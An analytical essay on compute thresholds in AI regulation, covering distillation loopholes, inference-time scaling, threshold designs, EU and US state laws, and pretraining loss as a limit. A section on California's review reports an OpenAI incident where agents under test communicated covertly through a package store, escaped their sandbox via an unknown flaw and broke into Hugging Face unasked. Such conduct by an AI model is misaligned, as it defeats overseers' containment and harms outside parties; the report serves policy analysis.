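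Model expansion, enlarging a trained model and training the new parts, saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest setting the threshold for expanded models at half the usual figure, or a fifth to be safe.

The remaining loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe covers distillation and two related techniques for models that train by trial and error. In "kickstarting", a new model learns from a trained model's demonstrations and can surpass it. In "reincarnation", a developer uses a previously trained model to speed up the training of a new one. They estimate that such methods reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that a company never releases and uses only to produce a student below it.

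They say a government could fix this by regulating any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or by setting a threshold ten times lower for students. The student in the example would fall under the first rule, because its teacher used 10^26 operations. Under the second, the EU's threshold for students would drop to 10^24, and the student would exceed it only if the compute used to generate its training data counted.

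Both remedies have problems. The tenfold figure rests partly on comparisons of model size, and a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a tenth of the training compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens. Epoch AI's later guess is lower for general ability and much higher for some narrow skills, so a single correction will often be wrong. The rule about teachers would also cover very small projects. Pistillo and Villalobos mention that a team of six developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A small team that queries a commercial model usually can't find out how much compute the model's training took.

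The Commission's guidelines close part of the gap, since they count the compute used to produce reused weights and privately generated data. Under the guidelines, a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model internally for processes essential to a product. The company might therefore have duties for a hidden teacher model, though it is unclear whether using the model to produce training data is enough. Detecting whether a developer used distillation to avoid a threshold is a harder problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that European and American rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical means of checking for such avoidance.

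### Why the floor depends on the frontier

The lag formula in its simplest form assumes that everyone trains from scratch. Suppose instead that a follower can distil from a model that already has the capability, and that this divides the compute it needs by s. The diffusion lag becomes

T = ln(F(0)/(sB)) / ln g

which is shorter by ln s/ln g years. If methods improve tenfold a year, a threefold saving brings the capability forward by about six months and a hundredfold saving by two years. If they improve only threefold a year, the same savings are worth one year and about four. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because the estimates of g come from a period when followers could already distil, so g includes some of the benefit.

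The follower gets this saving only if it has access to a suitable teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies ahead of them. Publishing a teacher's weights helps followers even more, because they can run or adapt the model itself.

A frontier ceiling can therefore also slow the fall of the floor. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project made this argument in August 2026 in response to the worry that limits on American companies would let China win. If those companies built weaker models, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from or steal, and worse algorithms to steal.

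The argument applies only to capabilities that a ceiling prevents or delays, not to those that existing models already have, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. One rule that Lifland and colleagues propose might make copying existing capabilities easier. If companies had to spend 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers, they would probably sell more answers at lower prices, and some customers would use those answers for distillation.

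A company could also withhold its strongest model from the public. This would prevent followers from distilling it and would not limit training. Epoch AI thinks this could make it hard for companies with less compute to keep up. But thieves could still take the weights, and an accident could still happen inside the company. A ceiling would also help with those dangers.

### How much did the Chinese companies copy?

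How much a ceiling would slow other developers depends on how much they rely on distillation, and the American and Chinese governments disagree about that. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was making the requests. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and greatly reduced their costs and development times. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

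China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. In November an American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

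The agencies have stronger evidence that copying happened than of how much it helped. For example, they list GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first came out, so it could only have contributed to later versions.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training; the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens. But Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress, partly because they still had to do their own reinforcement learning.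 *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that losing access to a frontier model's answers would not hamper the Chinese companies much, although those answers give a student model a very good start in reasoning.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, other improvements would have to cut it by a further factor of 3.3 to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation would then account for about half of the catching up on a logarithmic scale, and people could reasonably describe that share as either the main reason or one factor among several. However, the evidence for a threefold reduction is weak, and the reduction may not apply equally to all six companies.

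If these numbers are right, a ceiling on American companies would delay Chinese ones by months, or perhaps a year or two, but wouldn't stop them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent companies than for big technology firms with plenty of their own data.

Groups with little compute depend on other people's models far more than any of these companies do. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter to its next large model. Under the same assumptions about length, those exchanges contained between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. That could be nearly all the text a small group needs to add one skill to a downloaded model.

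Such a group doesn't have to query an American model itself. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot has released models with open weights. Abilities can pass this way from an American company to a Chinese one, and then to anyone who downloads the Chinese company's model. Governments can benefit too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes how researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for China's armed forces. If a ceiling kept the American company from building a more dangerous model, everyone who relies on copying its abilities would have to wait for someone else to build one.

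## Inference-time computing

Anyone who has a trained model, whether they built, distilled or copied it, can improve its results by using more compute each time it runs, which is called inference-time scaling. This doesn't change the model's parameters or add to its training compute, so it can make a model more useful or more dangerous without bringing it closer to a compute threshold.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

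The simplest method is to let the model write out more reasoning before it answers, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential scaling. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so the model can split a problem into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach. By the inference formula, ten times as many tokens take ten times as many operations. Very long chains of reasoning take somewhat more, because the model also compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score in competition mathematics from around 20 to around 80 per cent (described in Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 2026).

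In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same problem many times and the user keeps one answer. To choose it, the user may test each attempt with a program, have a second model score the attempts, or take the most common answer.

Teams of agents combine the two methods. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and software exploit development. With a budget of 100 agents, parallel teams of ten beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Lone agents do badly on average, so even the best of many may be poor, and a single large team gets only one chance at a good result.

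At the same dollar cost, the small teams also beat a frontier model on half the tasks. By the training formula, a 27-billion-parameter model would need to train on more than 60 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Teams don't always help this much. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel subagents raised scores by about one to five points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. Wang and colleagues could score every team's result automatically and keep the best, which probably explains some of the difference.

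### One chance in a hundred

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, that the attempts are independent, and that the user can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of 300 about 95 per cent of the time. Running all of them takes 100 or 300 times as much compute as one attempt. A user who stops at the first success makes fewer attempts on average, about 63 with a limit of 100 and about 95 with a limit of 300.

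The formula often overestimates success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that it gives an upper limit when p is an average over many problems, because some problems are much harder than others. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. The formula predicts 96 per cent success in ten tries, but the model's success rates on the individual problems imply only 61 per cent. The model almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128 problems.

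The same thing can happen when the average success rate is 1 per cent. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time on half of a set of tasks and never on the rest, its average is 1 per cent. But 100 attempts at each task solve only about 43 per cent of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. Switching to another model may not help much either, since Iyengar found that two models tended to fail on the same problems.

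Checking can fail too. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of picking a right answer approaches

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right, wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred limits success to about 50 per cent, however many attempts are made. After 100 attempts, the chance of success is about 44 per cent, compared with 63 per cent with a perfect checker. Voting, which picks the most common answer, can be worse. In Iyengar's data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one attempt was right on up to 98 per cent of problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43 per cent.

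Bay and Yearick list a few kinds of work that can be checked well, such as programs with tests and proofs that a computer can verify. Hacking can often be checked well too, since an attacker can try an exploit on a private copy of the software. Someone trying to make a pathogen would have to check the model's suggestions in a laboratory, which is slow and takes skill. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites information about chemical and biological weapons as an example of misuse that needs good performance on only a few tasks. That is true, but a beginner with 300 sets of instructions, of which three work, is not much better off than a beginner with only one.

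### Exchanging training for inference

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI described how developers could trade training compute and inference compute for each other. As a rule of thumb, developers could train a model with a tenth of the compute and keep its performance by using 10 to 100 times as much at inference. For tasks where results are easy to check and failures do no harm, possibly including hacking, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a million times more inference compute could make up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute.

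In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule on newer models. To score 70 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Either figure fits the older estimate. The increase in inference operations may be smaller than the increase in tokens, because models trained with less compute usually have fewer parameters and so use fewer operations per token.

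Ord worries that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. If each tenfold reduction in training compute requires 14 to 25 times as much inference compute, a thousandfold reduction requires about 3,000 to 16,000 times as much, so Ord's figure is reasonable if the ratio holds over that range. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it does. In every period studied, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

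The benefits also vary between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth of the compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional inference on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained at least as much as the larger on a test of tool use. Harder tests tended to favour the larger model.

This is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning alone can't replace several orders of magnitude of training compute. But the study left out repeated attempts with a checker, where Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest trade-offs between training and inference compute. Ord's worry is still unresolved for hacking.

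### Training a model to reason

Extra inference compute helps a model more if it has been trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training had taken little compute at first. For OpenAI's o1, it had probably taken less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably based on. o1 scored 77 per cent on the graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, compared with 50 per cent. Epoch AI thought that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made hardly any difference. Part of the improvement came from inference, since o1 also reasoned for much longer before answering.

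Developers soon used far more compute for this stage. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4 in 2025. Cursor built Composer 2.5, a programming model from May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter, reports that 85 per cent of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training. If that figure is right, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had. The European Commission normally makes a company responsible for a model it modifies at a much lower threshold, one third of the original model's compute.

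Ruiloba Portilla notes that MIRI's draft agreement would ban post-training runs above 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for training in general.

Reasoning training makes compute totals harder to interpret. An operation used for it may add much more ability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability. Reasoning training is also partly inference, because the model has to write practice attempts before it can learn from them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the generation stage in training the Olmo 3 reasoning models as functionally identical to running a model for users on a large scale. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

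The formulas for inference and training imply that writing accounts for a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning if the model trains once on everything it writes. But *SortedRL* (2026) reports that writing attempts of up to 16,000 tokens can take 70 per cent of the computing resources. Chips spend much of their time during writing waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, a cluster performs about half as many operations per day in reinforcement learning, so a developer can run it about twice as long before reaching the same compute threshold.

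Researchers disagree about what this training adds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes one view, that the training mostly sharpens patterns of reasoning the model already prefers. The evidence for this view is that the original model does as well as the trained one, or better, when both get many attempts. If this view is right, reasoning training lets a model do in one attempt what it could previously do in many. A person with enough compute and a good way to check answers could then have already gotten the same ability from the original model.

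Inference can also produce data for further training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It searched through thousands of continuations before each move, which made it play much better than it could without search, and then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen. It repeated this cycle for about 1,160 rounds, searching with the improved program each time. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players rated in the low 3,000s.

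If the same method worked for language models, the next model could do with little computing what had previously required a large data centre. Ord had seen no company succeed at this by October 2025. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the necessary conditions now exist, since inference is getting cheaper and developers are training smaller models on more text. However, Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that anyone has carried out the whole process.

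### Who can afford it

A frontier model can run on a few chips, but heavy inference can require many more. The table uses the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from earlier and assumes each attempt at a task takes a million tokens. The times are for 16 H100 chips, the number MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, running at a tenth of peak speed.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Operations | Time on 16 chips |
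|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 × 10^21 | about 13 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 | about 3.6 years |

A small group could easily make the 300 attempts in the earlier example, but only someone with a large data centre could make three million in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half of its compute that year to serve customers. Half of that capacity is more than 50,000 times what the 16 chips provide.

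The need for more inference is somewhat reassuring about accidents. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, they may be possible only in large clusters that governments already monitor. Ord adds that a developer whose model needs 100 times the usual inference can do only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. The first very capable systems might then cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they were widely used. However, a frontier developer can run its best model for a very long time on a few internal tasks, including AI research, and the model's training compute gives little idea of what it might achieve.

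Whether high inference costs deter misuse depends a lot on how many successes the criminal needs. Fraudsters send large numbers of messages, so a high cost per message would deter them. A hacker may need only one working exploit. Ord argues that heavy inference makes stolen or downloaded weights less valuable to people who want to run a model at scale, but increases some risks from people who care about only a few tasks.

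High costs don't protect anyone for long, either. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same, and the cost had fallen about threefold even though each token was more expensive. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates for a broader set of tests varied widely, with a median fall in cost of 73-fold a year.

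If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, somebody with $50 will be able to afford it after about 4.3 years if the price falls fivefold a year, three years if it falls tenfold and 1.6 years if it falls 73-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities.

The largest developers benefit from efficiency too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So inference-time scaling, like better training methods, lets small groups get last year's expensive results (an access effect) and lets the companies with the most chips get new ones (a performance effect).

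### What the law leaves out

None of the training-compute thresholds that Ansari reviewed in September 2026 imposes any duty tied to inference. In Ansari's example, such thresholds can miss an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations but might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, making up for the smaller training run would take roughly 200 to 600 times as much inference per task, if it worked at all. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add controls on how people run models.

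Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires their developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks. But developers normally have to make that assessment only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 10^24 would be exempt. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, whatever its training compute. According to Ord, California's SB 53 doesn't allow this.

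Even a developer that has to test its model may not use enough inference to find a rare but dangerous ability. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a success. A group with 16 chips and a good way to check each attempt could get a success in about two weeks.

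## Where to set the threshold and how to move it

Better training methods, distillation and heavy inference all make training compute a weaker guide to what people can do with a model. A government that wants to examine only some models still needs a rule for choosing them. Any rule will sometimes miss a dangerous model and sometimes cover a harmless one. Designs differ in which mistake they make more often and in whether the mistakes get worse over time.

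### Five designs

A developer can look up a fixed threshold before training begins. How quickly more companies cross it depends on how fast they increase their compute. A start-up that trains with 10^24 operations today and quadruples its compute every year, as the largest developers have done, will reach 10^25 in about 20 months. If it spends the same amount each year and benefits only from cheaper chips, it will take nearly seven years. Someone worried about misuse would object instead that models just below the threshold keep getting better.

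A threshold could instead follow the largest training run, for example at a tenth of its compute, which would keep the number of companies above it small. But setting it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies seldom publish. A single exceptional run would also move the threshold for every company. If one company used 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival using 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, although its model was no safer than before. Leading companies that train efficiently could also fall below the threshold. David Sacks puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, which would set the threshold at 10^26, more than most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used. The design would do almost nothing against misuse. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the capability floor falls tenfold, the gap between the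 threshold and the floor widens fortyfold every year.

A threshold that falls as methods improve keeps roughly the same level of ability in scope, which is what people worried about misuse want. MIRI's draft treaty uses a falling threshold as a ban, but the same approach could also determine who has to report or test. The rate is hard to choose. If a government assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year and the true figure is tenfold, its threshold will be 37 times too high after three years. The reverse mistake would make the threshold 37 times too low, and it would cover many harmless models. Even at the right rate, more developers come into scope each year, most of them with models that nobody working on accidents would find new or interesting.

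Legislators can also combine compute with company size. A rule for companies that use more than 10^26 operations *and* earn more than a certain amount covers fewer companies than the compute threshold alone, while a rule that joins the two conditions with "or" covers more. Legislators who want to spare small firms therefore use "and".

In the remaining design, which Heim and Koessler recommend, the compute threshold only selects models for testing, and the test results determine what happens next. Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose that 20 models a year exceed the threshold, that these include 80 per cent of the dangerous models, and that tests detect a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time. The government then finds 72 per cent of the dangerous models. If it lowers the threshold tenfold, it might have to test 200 models to cover 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and would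 find about 86 per cent. The extra 14 percentage points would require ten times as much testing, which might be well worth it for pathogens but for few other risks.

Transformer defends the compute filter by comparing it with the alternatives. Testing every model would mean thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no such danger, and small companies would suffer most. Other filters, such as the number of users, track ability less closely than compute does, and many can be measured only after release. For capable models that use little compute, the article points to versions of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It fairly calls this "a bit of a fudge", since a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the testing requirement applied.

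| Design | If the aim is to prevent accidents | If the aim is to prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Covers most leaders, but an efficient one can stay below it | Leaves out small models that improve every year |
| Follows the largest run | Concentrates on a few companies, using figures they keep secret | Moves further from the capability floor every year |
| Falls with efficiency | Covers the frontier along with many familiar models | Fits best, if the rate is right and inspectors can cope with the numbers |
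| Compute and company size | Covers big companies, but not a rich start-up without sales | Leaves out small developers |
| Compute, then tests | Works well for new abilities, if the tests are safe to run | Works above the threshold, while models below it go untested |

### The laws in force

The European Union presumes systemic risk above a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, but allows exceptions. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 of the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so, and says the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold,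 since the same ability now takes less compute, but a regulator who wants to keep up with the state of the art might raise it as the leading companies use more compute.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is reasonably well placed for accident risk, but for misuse risk it was too high from the start to catch some of the models that matter. DeepSeek-R1 and Evo 2 each took less than half that many operations to train. The Commission would have to designate such models one at a time to cover them.

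California's SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish some information when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. Only a developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must publish a full safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Covering internal use fits the accident argument, because a model can escape its developer's control before it is released. The 10^26 threshold fits less well now that a leading company trains most of its models below it.

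New York's RAISE Act shares the 10^26 threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, all three states' laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

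That is a good argument for light duties, but it doesn't justify a high threshold. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks on which governments can base later policy. If so, when a law leaves out an efficient frontier model, the government loses both a safety report and some of the evidence it could use to judge whether the threshold is in the wrong place. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the design questions that California still has to settle as it implements the law.

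### California's review and the Hugging Face intrusion

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites both dangers in a single clause: apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated security protocols, sometimes alone and sometimes together.

OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion at Hugging Face describes agents doing that. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a very capable internal-only research model. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the rest of the company's systems. Some safeguards were off so that the results would show what the model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but the research model was responsible for most of the activity.

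The agents had found a way to communicate through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for developers. OpenAI had seen agents do this in May, and in early July agents compromised Artifactory badly enough to cause an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to escape the sandbox and reach the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the way they used login details that other organisations had left publicly exposed. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI concludes that the intrusion was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

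This is awkward for a rule that uses compute to select models and then relies on testing them, because here the test itself was dangerous. The model that did most of the damage had not been released, so duties that begin at release would have come too late. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable precaution but wasn't using it where it was needed, and a different compute threshold would not have helped.

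The review's recommendations, published in November, are mostly not based on how many operations a model took to train. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The review proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

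If California adopted the baseline standards as the governor's office describes them, every company would have some duties, though 10^26 might still determine which companies have extra ones. Independent testing during training would have been relevant to the OpenAI case, and the cap on self-improvement is aimed at loss of control. Covering small developers would help with misuse, although a shutdown order can't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But a standard strict enough for OpenAI could ruin a company of ten people. SB 53 separately requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions, so the threshold will also be under review.

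### The dispute over 10^25

The same trade-off has divided people over federal law. Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 operations because a higher one leaves out powerful models, including most of its own. David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would bring in developers of less capable systems. According to EconoTimes, he argues that big companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small firms and independent developers, so a safety law would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

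The cost could be considerable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the federal principles Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Hosting an auditor on site would be a noticeable burden for a start-up.

Sacks's comparison with the leading models is less solid. If a leading Claude model took, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, the proposed threshold is only a fifth of that. Sacks and Anthropic can both be right about the models they have in mind. If they are, no single compute threshold can cover the efficient leading developers without also covering those who use as much compute to train less capable models.

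His worry will grow, however, as more companies can afford runs of this size. At half its peak speed, an H100 chip takes about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If we assume that renting one costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could easily afford. A run of 10^26 costs about $110 million.

By the lag formula, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about a year or two of better methods, so a legislature that chose 10^25 to limit misuse would soon have to lower it again.

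A revenue test addresses Sacks's objection, because if a federal law copied California's $500 million revenue threshold, a start-up below it could train with 10^25 or even 10^26 operations without taking on the heaviest duties. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's proposal as a threshold for large developers, so the two sides may disagree less than it seems.

But the misuse argument applies to exactly this kind of start-up. Even a well-meaning one could train a capable model and publish the parameters, perhaps to attract customers, and people with bad intentions could then download them. If methods improve tenfold a year and the improvements reach everyone, then two years from now the $11 million run will produce a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today. The law would still exempt the company because its revenue would be small.

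The revenue test is a poor fit for accidents too. Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers, but a start-up can raise billions of dollars for research before it sells anything. It might train one of the world's most capable models and use it only internally. SB 53 would require it to report critical incidents but not to publish a safety framework. A test based on spending would extend the framework requirement to such a company.

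A law could spare small companies most of the expense by exempting them from frameworks and audits, while a public body tested their models at public expense before they published the parameters. This would suit misuse better than accidents, and the government would need enough testers. It would also still need a filter to decide which small companies' models to test.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

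Training compute is becoming a weaker guide to a model's ability, so some people at the leading companies would rather measure the model itself. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). As a first step, he published the losses of OpenAI's own models.

The formula for loss is the one that a student model's training reduces in distillation, averaged over N tokens of text that the model didn't see in training:

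L = −(1/N) Σ log q(x_t)

Here q(x_t) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and perplexity is e^L. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better prediction also means better compression, because a token to which the model gives a higher probability takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki thinks progress in AI comes mainly from training ever better compressors, and that other techniques mostly put the resulting intelligence to use.

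OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 40 per cent to 47 and then 48 per cent. Nobody could have said beforehand which new abilities would come with each of these seemingly small steps.

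A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it automatically accounts for algorithmic progress in pretraining. When a developer finds a better training method, the same training compute produces a lower loss. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and loss changes more predictably than scores on particular tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) explains why, using multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but not if they get 45, 10 and 5. To predict the score, a researcher has to predict how the model divides probability among the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one.

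Pachocki suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He admits several problems, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises: losses are hard to compare between companies, loss doesn't measure what a model can do or reflect progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data.

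### What the acceleration means

How soon a limit would affect anyone depends on how fast loss is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It finds that the loss of successive models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI's unreleased model would have taken about 16 months at the old rate and takes a little over two at the new one.

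The estimate rests on 13 models and one set of code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, and reports Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test on.

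Another objection is consistent with the data. The curve is nearly flat for a long time, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This is plausible given METR's rates, which average out to a fall in loss of about 0.047 a year over the four years since GPT-3.5, roughly twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If gw is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is speeding up the research instead, the decline may not slow, and models could reach a limit that seemed distant within a couple of generations.

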